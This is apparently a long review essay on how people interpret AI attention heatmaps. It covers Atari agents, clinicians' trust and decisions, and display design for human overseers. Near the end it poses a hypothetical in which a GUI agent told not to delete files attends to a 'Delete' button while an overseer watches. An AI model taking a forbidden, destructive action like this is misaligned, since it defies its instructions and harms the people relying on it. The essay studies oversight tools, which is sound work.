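Testing whether people read purposes correctly requires a model whose goal is known. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) provides something close to this. It gave two models that process both pictures and text, Qwen and Gemma, the goal of either searching a picture or viewing it freely, and made maps from their attention weights. It then compared these maps with where people had looked when given the same goals. In pictures that contained the search target, Qwen's free-viewing maps had an average correlation of 0.41 with the gaze of people viewing freely and 0.22 with the gaze of people searching.

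The attention maps therefore contained some information about what someone had asked the model to do. This part of the research didn't test human readers, who might not be able to use that information. In the experiments inspired by Yarbus, judges sometimes failed to recognise a person's task even when software could identify it from the same eye movements.

In *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024), participants saw a record of another agent's movements and chose which of two goals it was pursuing, earning a small bonus for each correct answer. They generally found this difficult. An experimenter could score people's readings of attention maps in the same way, by showing them Qwen's maps and asking whether the model had been searching or viewing freely. To test whether people see a purpose at all, the experimenter would also have to include maps from a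 model with no assigned goal, and let people answer that it wasn't trying to do anything.

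## How researchers and users describe heatmaps in their own words

In most of those experiments, people chose between answers the researchers had written. Free descriptions of a heatmap are better evidence of what people think of by themselves, because no one prompts them to mention a purpose.

### What researchers wrote about game-playing programs

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers for places where researchers used saliency maps to make claims about agents, meaning programs that act. They found 46 such claims in 11 papers, all about programs that had learned to play Atari video games by trial and error.

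All 46 claims treated the highlighted area as what the agent was focusing on. Forty also included an explanation of what the agent had learned or why it behaved as it did. Only three came with further evidence, one from extra runs of the game and two from changing the game to see how the agent responded.

Some of the claims explicitly attribute purpose to the agent. In one game, the agent "correctly ignores" distant cars in favour of "much more dangerous" ones nearby. In a racing game, the highlighting moves from the other cars to the mileage board shortly before the goal, and the paper comments that "the agent celebrates in advance". Another paper reports that an agent noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear how anyone could show this claim to be false.

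The figure of 40 overstates how often researchers saw a purpose, because it includes explanations like a network having learned to split the paddle into a left and a right side. Seventeen of the 46 claims come from one paper, *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents* (2018), which describes its program as having a "left gaze" and a "right gaze". The 11 papers were in the sample because they used maps to explain behaviour, so the counts don't show how common the habit is among researchers in general. Still, nine of the claims were based on attention built into the program, so they are the closest to the manager's second screen. Eight of these nine offered an explanation, and none came with a test.

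### From a bright tunnel to a failed test

In Breakout, a player can dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks and send the ball through it to hit the top rows from behind. Programs that learn the game seem to do this too, which has become a famous example of an AI strategy. Atrey and colleagues trained a program and made a saliency map of one moment in a game, and the tunnel was bright on the map. The obvious interpretation is that the program has learned to aim at tunnels.

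To test this story, the researchers split it into what is bright on the heatmap (the bricks), what the program has learned to recognise (a partly finished tunnel) and what it does as a result (moves the paddle to send the ball there). If the story is right, the bright area should move when the tunnel is moved.

The researchers used ToyBox, a version of the Atari games that lets an experimenter set the position of every object. They slid the bricks sideways, keeping the tunnel intact. The tunnel dimmed when it moved left and brightened when it moved right. The paddle was on the right, so its distance from the tunnel might have mattered. They therefore also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern of brightness did not return. The tunnel's brightness depended heavily on its position on the screen, which the story about aiming does not explain.

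This test measured the map, not where the program then sent the ball, so the program may still aim at some tunnels. But the inference from a bright tunnel on the map to a general strategy failed.

A second example comes from Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. On the heatmap, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's character, perhaps because the program used the score to keep its place on a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in several ways, such as resetting it to zero every few moments. The program then earned fewer points, typically because it died early, so the displayed score probably did influence it. But the brightness of the score hardly changed, so someone watching only the map could not have told that the program was playing badly.

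The researchers, who study saliency maps for a living, also thought from watching Amidar that enemies became brighter as they came closer, which would suggest that the program was watching out for them. Over 1,000 frames, brightness was at best weakly related to distance, and moving the enemies barely changed their brightness.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are good for exploring ideas about an agent but cannot confirm them. Six years later, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still described exploration as the maps' main use in this field and proposed more systematic measurements.

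### What newcomers said about a tank

Researchers who publish papers may have reasons to tell a good story. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, collected descriptions from 124 people who had never taken an AI course. Participants watched a program control a tank surrounded by four objects, one in each quadrant. At each of 14 decisions, the tank had to attack one of the objects. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points if it or its allies were harmed.

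Participants predicted the tank's target and then saw what it attacked. One group saw nothing else. A second also saw saliency maps, a third also saw reward bars, and a fourth saw both. The reward bars showed how many points of each kind the program expected from each possible attack.

The researchers assumed that people could read the maps the way they read gaze. They write that the maps let participants "infer intention from the agent's 'gaze'", and cite research on human players who could see each other's gaze. They also took their colour scale from Newn and colleagues' comparison of gaze displays.

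At the end, participants described how the program made its decisions. The researchers gave 100 points to anyone who explained that it acts consistently, tries to maximise its score, attacks enemies rather than friends and prefers large, healthy targets. They adjusted the total for finer insights and mistakes. People who saw both saliency maps and reward bars scored higher than people who saw neither (p = .005), and the published statistics imply a gap of about 23 points. Scores also differed reliably between everyone who had seen reward bars and everyone who had not (p = .012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not statistically significant (p = .086).

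Forty-six people wrote that the program was trying to maximise its score, which was its actual goal. Of these, 36 had seen reward bars, which showed points directly, though only half of all participants had seen them. The researchers credit the saliency maps with helping people notice that the tank behaved differently when it was about to die. But only 15 people mentioned this. Ten of them had seen maps, as had about half of all participants, so the difference could easily be chance.

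Participants often described the tank as if it had a mind. In the top-scoring answer, printed in Anderson and colleagues' 2019 report of the experiment, a participant who had seen both displays wrote that the agent "began worried about damaging its allies" and "focused little on its own health". Another participant, who had seen only saliency maps, wrote that the tank "will throw itself to wherever it thinks it will deal the most damage". A third, who had also seen only saliency maps, gave up on predicting it because "this agent is rogue and insane".

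The participant who gave the best answer wrote about worry, so people can use such language and still understand the program well. Other participants credited the program with aims it did not have. The researchers took off 15 points if someone wrote that the tank tried to preserve itself, because it didn't.

It is harder to say whether the maps influenced this language, because everyone had watched the tank choose targets and shoot at them, and the researchers did not count how often each group used words like "worried". The maps also seem to have had little influence on people's reasoning. When participants explained their predictions, those with saliency maps referred to the current state of the game in 11.2 of 14 decisions on average, almost the same as those with no explanation (11.6). People with saliency maps imagined what the next map would show about once per session, while people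 with only reward bars imagined the next bars 3.5 times. Participants did not often say what they would do in the tank's place, though the theory of projection might suggest they would. They could have projected without saying so.

### What clinicians say

People who oversee a model usually look at its heatmaps for work, as doctors do when software marks a medical image. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts in Thailand about systems that help read chest X-rays. One of the AI experts said, "Heatmap shows what the AI is looking at." A radiologist compared the AI to "a friend double-checking for me". Another said that if the AI flagged something she hadn't seen, "I'll recheck that spot."

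A friend who double-checks has a purpose, but someone can recheck a spot just because it is marked. The interviewers showed no heatmaps, so these remarks were about heatmaps in general. The phrase "looking at" is translated from Thai.

Other clinicians talk about heatmaps more as they might about an instrument. The trainee doctors in *Co-Annotator* (2026), who used AI to examine scans for an eye disease, liked heatmaps best as suggestions and wanted them reduced to "2 or 3 main points of interest". When the colour spread too widely, they switched it off to "kill the noise", as one of them put it. The seven radiologists in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025) complained of "very broad and generic" highlights. They wanted more precise marks, and none of their complaints concerned any intention behind the highlights.

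Highlighted text is closer to the case of the manager's contract. *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025) asked 32 clinicians about several kinds of explanation, including highlighted words. One approved of highlights on words such as "cardiac" because "my brain thinks those are important too". This fits Yang and colleagues' theory that people compare a map with the one they would have drawn. Highlights on "of" and "with" bothered several clinicians, one of whom called them "random". They apparently did not assume that the model had a reason for marking these words. A brief search found no comparable study of drivers.

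Participants may also get their vocabulary from the researchers. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) told 47 neurosurgeons that a saliency map showed where the model "focuses most of its attention", although the researchers had coloured the map by hand as an illustration. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) showed saliency maps to 200 people and asked, "Based on the heatmap, which class is the model focusing on?" If participants then talk about focus, they may only be repeating the researchers' words.

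### When "looking at" is only shorthand

A manager who says "the model is looking at clause 14" may mean only that the heatmap shows the clause in red. People say that a house looks out over the sea without believing that the house can see. If such remarks are shorthand, neither the claims that Atrey and colleagues collected nor the interviews with clinicians show that anyone believed a model had a purpose.

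Experts use this kind of shorthand too. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model for reading medical scans, accepts that attention weights are not faithful explanations by themselves. It then describes errors in which the model "looks in the right place but draws the wrong conclusion". Here the phrase means specifically that the most attended region overlapped the relevant part of the image but the answer was still wrong. Anderson and colleagues likewise write of their agent's "paranoia", meaning that it expected penalties for harming its allies even when it was attacking enemies, because it had sometimes attacked allies at random during training. In both cases, the writers could drop the mental language without losing any meaning.

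Saying that a model is "looking at" an abnormality can be misleading even when nobody means it literally. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested a medical model on 637 chest X-rays and found that its attention covered the true location of an abnormality less than it covered boxes placed elsewhere in the image (0.037, against 0.042 to 0.052).

People who say a model is "looking" at something may believe it or may be using shorthand. One way to find out is to ask them to say the same thing without the word "looking". Their later actions and expectations are better evidence, because people can give a careful answer when challenged and still rely on the literal meaning afterwards.

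| What the manager does or expects next | Weakest claim that would explain it |
|---|---|
| Rereads clause 14 | Location: the mark is there |
| Doesn't check clause 14, because the model "has been over it" | Processing: the model took the clause in |
| Expects a different recommendation if someone deletes the clause | Influence: the clause affected the output |
| Expects the model to look for protection elsewhere in the contract if the supplier refuses to change the clause | Purpose: the model wants a secure supply |

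The manager could use a simple rule to predict that the model will object to thirty days' notice again in the next draft. That rule gives no basis for expecting the model to try another route to the same end, such as a penalty for leaving early. Someone who expects this is treating the model as having an aim, whatever words they use.

The same approach would work for the Breakout story. If a researcher wrote that the program "aims at tunnels" only as shorthand for a bright patch, they should have no particular expectation about what happens when the tunnel moves. Surprise that the brightness doesn't follow the tunnel would show that they had taken the phrase as more than shorthand.

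Shorthand may also change meaning as it passes between people. Anderson and colleagues knew how they had calculated their saliency maps when they told participants about the AI's "eyeballs", but the participants had only the comparison. Dawson and colleagues' cursor experiment suggests that such explanations can affect how people read a mark. None of these studies tested this with heatmaps by telling some people that a model was looking at the coloured places and others that changing those places would change its output.

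## Experiments on trust and decisions when heatmaps are shown

A manager who wrongly believes that the model is worried about clause 14 may act no differently. The mistake matters more if it leads the manager to accept a bad recommendation or reject a good one. To test whether this happens, an experiment would have to record both the purpose people saw in a heatmap and what they then decided. None of the experiments described here recorded both, but several measured how heatmaps changed people's trust or decisions, and one also told some participants what the AI was for.

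### Stating a purpose and showing a heatmap

In *Modeling Reliance on XAI Indicating Its Purpose and Attention* (XAI is short for explainable AI), Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada (2023) had people judge 50 pictures with help from an image classifier. Some participants looked at bodies and decided whether each person was obese. Others looked at faces and decided whether each person was drowsy, which people found harder.

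Some participants saw a line at the bottom of the screen giving the AI's purpose, such as detecting tiredness for use in health counselling. Some also saw heatmaps with the AI's answers. These were Grad-CAM saliency maps, which the researchers described as the AI's "attention". An earlier group had rated the heatmaps as either easier or harder to interpret.

In the experiment, some participants decided whether to leave each picture to the AI before they knew its answer, while others saw its answer first and then accepted or rejected it. After every ten pictures, participants rated the AI on words that measured cognitive trust, such as "reliable" and "skilled", and emotional trust, such as "secure" and "comfortable". The researchers recruited 250 people and analysed the answers of 209. They used structural equation modelling to estimate, in a single statistical model, how the purpose statement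 and the heatmap affected trust and how trust affected people's decisions.

Stating the purpose had no consistent effect. It raised cognitive trust when people accepted or rejected the AI's answers in the easier task, but lowered it when people decided whether to leave pictures to the AI in the harder task. The researchers suggest that people may have doubted the purpose when they couldn't easily see how well the AI was doing.

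The results for heatmaps are clearest among people who accepted or rejected the AI's answers in the harder task. For them, showing a heatmap lowered both kinds of trust, and making it more interpretable raised both. The paper also reports similar effects on emotional trust among people who could leave pictures to the AI, but it is inconsistent about whether these occurred in the easier or the harder task.

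The finding that showing a heatmap lowered trust applies to a hypothetical heatmap with an interpretability rating of 0, although real heatmaps were rated from 1 to 5. The analysis used each heatmap's average rating, assigned a 0 to people who saw no heatmap, and estimated the effect of showing a heatmap separately from the effect of its interpretability. If a heatmap rated 0 lowered trust by three points, for example, and each point of interpretability raised it by one, a heatmap rated 3 would leave trust unchanged and a heatmap rated 4 would raise it. The results therefore suggest that people trusted the AI more when they could make sense of its heatmaps, but not that a typical heatmap was worse for trust than none.

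The evidence is also weaker than it appears. Each participant supplied up to five sets of ratings, and the analysis appears to count these as separate observations. Each combination of task and procedure has between 249 and 274 reported observations but only about 50 participants.

The trust ratings were a poor guide to what people did. In the harder task, people with more cognitive trust left fewer pictures to the AI and accepted fewer of its answers. The researchers had told everyone that the AI would learn from their answers, and suggest that people who trusted it may have wanted to teach it more. Using the AI less may also have been sensible, since people in the earlier group had judged the pictures more accurately than the AI.

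Maehigashi and colleagues expected a stated purpose to matter because goals and intentions are central to theory of mind. But participants read the purpose at the bottom of a screen, which is different from inferring it from a heatmap. The researchers did not report asking participants what they thought the AI was trying to do. They also estimated the effects of the purpose statement and the heatmap separately, so the results can't show whether knowing the purpose changed how people read the map.

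They do suggest that interpretable heatmaps may have made the AI seem more human in the harder task, which may have raised emotional trust. If so, people were treating the heatmap a little like gaze. But people might also feel more comfortable with an AI whose heatmaps mark the eyes just because the eyes are the right place to check for drowsiness.

### Another person's gaze on a chest X-ray

Researchers have tested both gaze displays and AI heatmaps as aids for reading chest X-rays, which allows a comparison between the manager's two screens. *Viewing another person’s eye movements improves identification of pulmonary nodules* (Litchfield, Ball and colleagues, 2010) reports three experiments with radiographers, the staff who take X-rays. Participants watched a searcher's gaze move over an X-ray for 20 seconds, then marked any nodules, small spots that can be an early sign of lung cancer,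 and said how confident they were. They scored higher for confidently marking real nodules and lower for false alarms, and the best possible score was 1.

In the first experiment, 24 first-year students scored 0.60 on average after seeing the gaze and 0.54 after looking at the X-ray for 20 seconds without it. The 24 experienced radiographers scored 0.59 with the gaze and 0.57 without it. The gaze came from either the best of five expert radiologists or the worst of five novices, and whose gaze it was made no reliable difference.

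The second experiment tested whether the gaze had to be relevant. The researchers told everyone who saw a gaze display that it came from an expert radiologist. This was true for some participants, but for others, the gaze laid over the X-rays came from someone who had been looking at abstract patterns. Students scored 0.79 with the expert's gaze and 0.66 with either the unrelated gaze or no gaze. Experienced radiographers did about equally well in all three conditions.

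In the third experiment, 40 students all believed that they were watching an expert.

| Whose gaze the students saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| An expert searching this X-ray for nodules | 0.75 |
| An untrained person searching this X-ray for nodules | 0.72 |
| An untrained person looking at this X-ray with no task | 0.62 |
| An expert searching a different X-ray | 0.61 |

In the experiment by Litchfield and colleagues, believing that the gaze was an expert's helped students only if the gaze led them to the right places. This is consistent with the cursor experiment by Dawson and colleagues, in which the explanation of a mark changed how people read it. Litchfield and colleagues never told anyone that a machine had produced the gaze, so their experiment doesn't show whether students would have used it differently if they had believed a machine produced it.

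The gaze from the wrong X-ray included the long pauses that experts make when they find something. If students had taken these pauses to mean "there is a nodule here", they should have marked more false nodules and scored worse than students who saw aimless looking, but the two groups scored almost the same. The students may have used the gaze as a hint about where to check, and then judged for themselves. But each group had only about ten students, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

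### AI advice on the same kind of image

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The clinicians diagnosed two patients without AI and six with it. A standard AI model made the predictions for three of those six, and a model the researchers had deliberately biased made them for the other three. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps explaining the predictions.

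According to the trade magazine McKnight's Senior Living, the 457 clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points.

The heatmaps did not help clinicians recover from the fall in accuracy, although they should have warned them about the bias. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a University of Michigan news article about the trial, reports that the heatmaps showed the AI "looking at" irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

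If a colleague diagnosed pneumonia while staring at a patient's bones, most doctors would want to know why. The clinicians may have largely ignored the heatmaps, and so not read them as gaze. Or they may have assumed that the AI had a good reason to look at the bones, which would be much closer to reading the heatmap as intention. The trial can't distinguish these explanations, because it measured the clinicians' diagnoses and not what they thought the highlights meant. Heatmaps also won't always reveal a problem, since people can make attention maps that mislead reviewers, just as they can mislead observers with their eyes.

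The next table compares this trial with the second experiment on gaze. Scores are comparable only within each row. "Sound" AI advice means advice from the standard model, which could still be wrong.

| Viewers and help | No help | Sound help | Misleading help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with a gaze display | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Experienced radiographers with a gaze display | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
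| Clinicians with AI predictions | 73.0% | 75.9% | 61.7% |
| Clinicians with AI predictions and heatmaps | 73.0% | 77.4% | No recovery |

Misleading gaze didn't help students but apparently did no harm, while misleading AI advice made clinicians perform worse than they did without help. The AI gave clinicians a diagnosis they could adopt, whereas the gaze display left students to reach their own, so these results don't show that people trust machines more than other people's gaze. A fair comparison would give everyone the same wrong diagnosis and show some people a colleague's gaze and others an AI heatmap marking the same places.

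Wrong AI results also affect specialists. *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation* describes a study by Bernstein and colleagues in which wrong results led radiologists to report more abnormalities that weren't there.

### What the heatmap adds to the advice

To isolate the effect of a heatmap, researchers have to give all participants the same AI advice and show the heatmap to only some participants. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues did this in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), in which 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions (areas of abnormal tissue) in 50 chest X-rays. All of them saw a score from the AI, with a score below 90 indicating a suspected lesion. Half also saw a heatmap explaining the score.

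Only seven of the X-rays contained a lesion, so a radiologist could have been right 86% of the time by never reporting one. The researchers therefore averaged accuracy on X-rays with lesions and accuracy on X-rays without them. This average was 83.8% with heatmaps and 79.1% with the score alone. Radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions either way, so the improvement came entirely from fewer false alarms. The published figures imply that false alarms fell from about 32% of the healthy X-rays to about 23%.

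Radiologists who saw heatmaps followed the AI more often when it was right than those who didn't (82.1% against 72.4%), and overruled it less often when it was wrong (50.8% against 57.7%). The second difference may be a sign of over-reliance, but it could also be chance, as the paper gives no statistical test for it. The AI's accuracy implies that it was wrong about only five of the 50 X-rays. On average, then, a radiologist with heatmaps followed correct advice on about four more X-rays than one without, and overruled wrong advice on about 0.3 fewer. The heatmaps clearly helped in this task, though they might not with a less accurate AI.

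The same researchers ran a similar experiment with 48 workers at a Siemens factory, who checked pictures of circuit boards for defects. Workers who saw heatmaps averaged 96.3% accuracy, compared with 88.6% for those who didn't. Here the heatmaps also helped people catch the AI's mistakes. Workers with heatmaps overruled 96.9% of its wrong predictions, while workers without them overruled 86.4%.

Senoner and colleagues say that heatmaps in general help experts overrule wrong advice, but only the factory results support this. A likely reason is that a worker can see at once whether a component is missing from the marked part of a circuit board, while a faint shadow on an X-ray may remain ambiguous however long a radiologist looks at it. A contract clause falls in between, because the manager can easily read it but may find it hard to judge whether thirty days' notice is a serious problem.

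These results could all occur even if people saw no purpose in the heatmap. The heatmap may help just by saving them from searching the whole picture.

### When heatmaps made no difference

Müller and colleagues describe two earlier experiments, by Chu and colleagues in 2020 and Nguyen and colleagues in 2021, in which people classified images no more accurately with heatmaps than without them. It did not seem to matter whether the maps marked highly relevant or completely irrelevant areas.

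If people had read the maps as they would read an expert's gaze, relevant marks should have helped them and irrelevant ones should have made them suspicious. They may have ignored the maps. Müller and colleagues suggest that the task was a poor test because people could see the whole picture and had little need for help.

Later results support this explanation. Saliency maps helped in Colin and colleagues' task with huskies and wolves, where people were unlikely to guess what the classifier relied on. The factory workers and radiologists could see the whole picture too, but they were looking for small faults that are easy to miss. A heatmap therefore seems to improve decisions only when it shows people something they need and can check. The manager can read all six pages of the contract, so marking an obvious clause may add nothing, but marking a definition on the last page might change the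 decision.

A heatmap may affect people's trust in a model even when it doesn't improve their accuracy. Müller and colleagues cite research by Nourani and colleagues showing that people can come to distrust a model that performs well if its maps make no sense to them. This agrees with the better-supported result from Maehigashi and colleagues, that trust rose with interpretability. In both cases, people may be judging the model by whether it seems to use the evidence they would use, as the theory of projection suggests.

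### Following advice without seeing a purpose

Over-reliance means following advice more than its accuracy justifies. People can over-rely on a source without thinking about its intentions, so over-reliance on an AI doesn't by itself show that they see it as a colleague with good intentions.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. For each mammogram, a supposed AI system suggested a category on the standard scale for suspicion of breast cancer. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Even among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

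The researchers had simulated the AI, so no model had any aim concerning these mammograms. The radiologists may have imagined one, but seeing ten correct suggestions in a row was reason enough to trust the eleventh.

The form of an explanation can also change how much people over-rely on it, even when it is only text. In *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, Spitzer and colleagues (2026) tested explanations from language models with radiologists. A list of possible diagnoses made the radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions, while step-by-step reasoning helped them rely on the model more appropriately. So if a heatmap makes people accept more wrong advice, its resemblance to gaze is only one possible cause.

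Attributing intentions to a model can also make people rely on it less. A manager who suspects that the model wants clause 14 to go unnoticed will probably reject its advice to sign. So we can't tell whether people are reading purpose into the heatmap from the number of wrong recommendations they accept.

An experiment could separate the two by giving everyone the same bad advice to sign the contract. Half of the participants would also see an attention map with clause 14 in red. The experimenter would tell some people in each half that the model was trained to protect buyers, and the others that it was trained to protect suppliers. Everyone would hear that its recommendations were equally accurate. People might well be more suspicious of a model trained to protect suppliers even without a map, so the important result is how the map changes their decisions.

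If people are only over-relying on the advice, the map should make them more willing to sign by about the same amount whichever model they think produced it. If they read purpose into the map, the same red clause should reassure them when they think the buyer's model produced it, because that model seems to have considered the risk on their behalf. It should alarm them when they think the supplier's model produced it, because that model seems to know about the risk and recommends signing anyway. People who react this way should also expect the model to pursue the same aim in the next draft. If they don't, the map may have affected their decision in another way, such as by making them read clause 14 more carefully and remember which side the model was trained to protect.

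## How to design and test a heatmap display for human overseers

A designer can choose how the second screen looks and what text appears beside the colours, but not what the manager believes about AI models. Researchers have tested a few of these design choices, measuring whether people read the display accurately or found it useful, but not whether they saw a purpose in the model.

### Bars and corrected colours for text

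Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether people read the colours themselves correctly. They showed 50 people 150 short reviews online, with every word in a shade of red. For each review, participants rated from 1 to 7 how important one of the words was to a model that classified reviews as positive or negative. The shades were random, so if people rated two equally red words differently, something other than the shade had influenced them.

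People's ratings mostly followed the colour. But when words had the same shade of red, people rated longer ones as more important, up to about eight letters. They also gave higher ratings to words in short sentences, strongly positive or negative words, and words they saw later in the session. These distortions were small. Judging by the published graphs, word length changed the ratings about a tenth as much as colour did. On the manager's contract, "thirty" might look slightly more important than "30" in the same shade, which would matter only if the scores were close.

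The higher ratings for emotional words suggest that people partly reported what would have mattered to them, as the theory of projection predicts. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3, "even though the AI coded it as red color". Another wrote that the model "probably didn't even notice the last name", which was shown in a pale colour, but pale colour doesn't support a claim about what the model processed.

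A second experiment, with 25 German speakers and a model that supposedly checked facts, confirmed the effects of word length, sentence length and order. In a third, 60 people saw real saliency scores in three forms: ordinary colours, a bar for each word, and corrected colours. For the corrected colours, Schuff and colleagues used their first results to predict which words people would misjudge, then made overrated words paler and underrated ones darker.

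The bars almost completely removed the effect of word length, probably because longer words no longer had larger coloured areas. The corrected colours removed the drift over the session but distorted the effect of word length in a new way. Most of the other distortions remained with both displays. People still judged a word partly by how its score ranked within the sentence.

Bars therefore seem the better choice when an overseer has to compare words. With corrected colours, two words with the same score can have different shades, so no simple legend can explain what a shade means. Bars also look much less like a gaze display. If resemblance to gaze leads people to see a purpose, bars should make them less likely to see one, but the experiment did not test this.

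### How much of the picture to colour

For images, a designer has to decide how much of the map to show. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, compared three displays of Grad-CAM maps, testing each with 30 people. The displays were an ordinary heatmap, contour lines like those on a hiking map, and a mask that showed only the areas above a cut-off score and made them all look the same.

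In each of 60 trials, participants saw nine versions of one map, each showing a different range of scores, and selected every version that captured a particular object well. The researchers deliberately chose maps that fitted the object poorly or only partly. They measured fit by dividing the area that the map and the object shared by the total area that the two covered, which gives a number from 0 to 1.

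When the fit improved by 0.1, people accepted about 0.80 more versions of the heatmap and 0.85 more of the contour lines, but only 0.44 more of the mask. People evidently used the gradations of colour to discount weakly marked areas, which a mask doesn't allow. Heatmaps and contours did not reliably differ, though people found contours more demanding.

People were also more forgiving of maps that covered too much than of maps that covered too little. On average, they accepted 3.6 of the nine versions when the map covered the object and much of its surroundings, and 2.4 when it covered only part of the object. A designer can therefore make a map seem better than it is by spreading the colour over a wider area. To prevent this, the designer could fix the range of scores before seeing any maps and use the same range for all of them.

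Zhao and colleagues asked participants only whether the map fitted the object, so they did not need to think about the model. The results concern the location claim, but a mistake about location can affect the other claims. An overseer who accepts a broad red patch as marking one button may then ask why the model cares about that button.

### Replacing the picture with a sentence

Another option is to replace the heatmap with a written conclusion. The Ticket to Ride researchers tested this with human gaze. Thirty people each played three games against an opponent whose gaze was tracked. In one game, they saw the opponent's gaze as a live heatmap. In the other two, they received written predictions from software that combined the opponent's gaze with the moves made so far. For example, the software might predict that the opponent was building a route from Washington to New Orleans through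 Nashville.

In one of these games, a prediction arrived every two minutes with reasons, such as which routes the opponent had repeatedly looked at. In the other, a shorter prediction arrived every minute without reasons. The software had identified plans in earlier recordings better than people who watched the gaze display, scoring 0.57 to their 0.37 on a measure that rewards finding the right plans and penalises wrong ones (a perfect score is 1).

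The sentences were not clearly better than the heatmap. Ten of the 30 players called the heatmap distracting, but ten also said the sentences took time to understand, mostly because they had to find the cities on an unfamiliar map. One player suggested highlighting the route as well. Players' ratings of the three displays did not reliably differ, and neither did most measures of mental effort.

A designer who copied this idea for the manager's second screen might print "The model intends to get clause 14 changed," which states a purpose as fact. Such statements were justified in the game software because every player had secret routes to complete, and the researchers could check the software's predictions against them. A display for a language model would need a similar record of correct predictions before it made such claims. "Without clause 14, the model recommends signing" is much easier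 to justify, because someone can test it by deleting the clause and running the model again.

### Four design choices that remain untested

The next four suggestions are based on related evidence. No experiment seems to have tested whether any of them changes how often overseers attribute a purpose to a model.

**The display should state what its colours measure.** The experiments with cursors and dots suggest that the explanation given for a mark can change how people read it. A caption on the manager's screen could read "Average attention weight in layer 20. This does not show why the model made its recommendation." But a caption may not be enough. Schuff's participants knew that redder words were supposed to have had more influence, and some still rated red words lower when they thought those words unimportant.

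**A heatmap display is better without eyes, moving dots or the phrase "looking at".** Some designers add such cues on purpose. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) describes a programming assistant with its own cursor, which is meant to show the AI's "attention", and a thought bubble that can read "Thinking...". In *It Felt a Bit Eerie* (2026), Yin, Chiang and colleagues built three versions of an AI writing assistant and tested them with 48 people. In one, a cursor moved through the text and typed each suggestion letter by letter. When the assistant had nothing to suggest, the cursor fidgeted and jumped about to look as if it was reading.

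People felt they understood the assistant's intentions better with the cursor, but it also made them feel watched. Some of that understanding may have been real, since the cursor moved to each place before a suggestion appeared there. But the fidgeting only imitated reading, and the researchers based it on how their colleagues had behaved when editing a text. Yin and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory, and what people feel they understand may be wrong. Removing all movement could hide the order of events. If that order matters, a row of still pictures, one for each word of the model's answer, could show it without a moving dot.

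**A heatmap display should show layers and heads separately.** In *One Forward Beats Two*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a model that finds buttons and other targets on a screen. For each layer, they calculated which area of the screenshot responded most strongly to the user's instruction. This area covered the correct target 69.0% of the time in the best middle layers, averaged over four sets of tests, but only 14.0% of the time in the last layer. Showing overseers only the last layer would therefore give them a very different picture from showing them layer 20, and averaging all the layers could hide the difference.

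Attention heads also differ, so a designer who shows only a few should choose them by a rule fixed in advance. Zhou, Lai and colleagues (*GUI-AIMA*, 2025) trained a model to choose where to click from its own attention weights. They gave more influence to heads that strongly connected the instruction with the picture, and used a special token to gather information from the whole instruction. With both changes, the model found the target 43.4% of the time on a difficult test, compared with 37.5% when they combined the weights in a simpler way.

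**The display should show how the model's output changes when the marked region is masked.** Beside clause 14, it might show that the model recommends signing with a probability of 30%, which rises to 65% without the clause but only to 31% without a randomly chosen clause of the same length. The third figure matters because removing any text can slightly change a model's output. These numbers describe influence directly and may leave the manager less to guess. They share the weaknesses of other masking tests, and the manager could still read purpose into them by deciding that the model "needs" clause 14 to make its case.

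### When a "delete" button lights up

Suppose an AI agent is working through a company's shared folder. Its instructions are "Move last year's invoices to the archive. Don't delete anything." The screen has an "Archive" button next to a "Delete" button. Before the agent's next click, the overseer sees an attention map of the screen with "Delete" in dark red. The overseer can let the agent continue or stop it.

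*Enhancing Visual Grounding for GUI Agents via Self-Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) made maps like this using the attention weights from the words a model generated to the parts of a screenshot. The paper reports that the model "correctly attends" to the upper right of the screen when instructed to pin a conversation. An overseer used to such descriptions could easily conclude that this agent is about to delete the invoices, or wants to.

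The map supports the location claim, but less precisely than a map over text would. Models divide a screenshot into patches, and Zhou and colleagues note that software often shrinks a large screenshot first, which leaves fewer patches. A single patch might contain "Delete" and the edge of "Archive". The overseer can check for this if the display draws patch outlines over the buttons.

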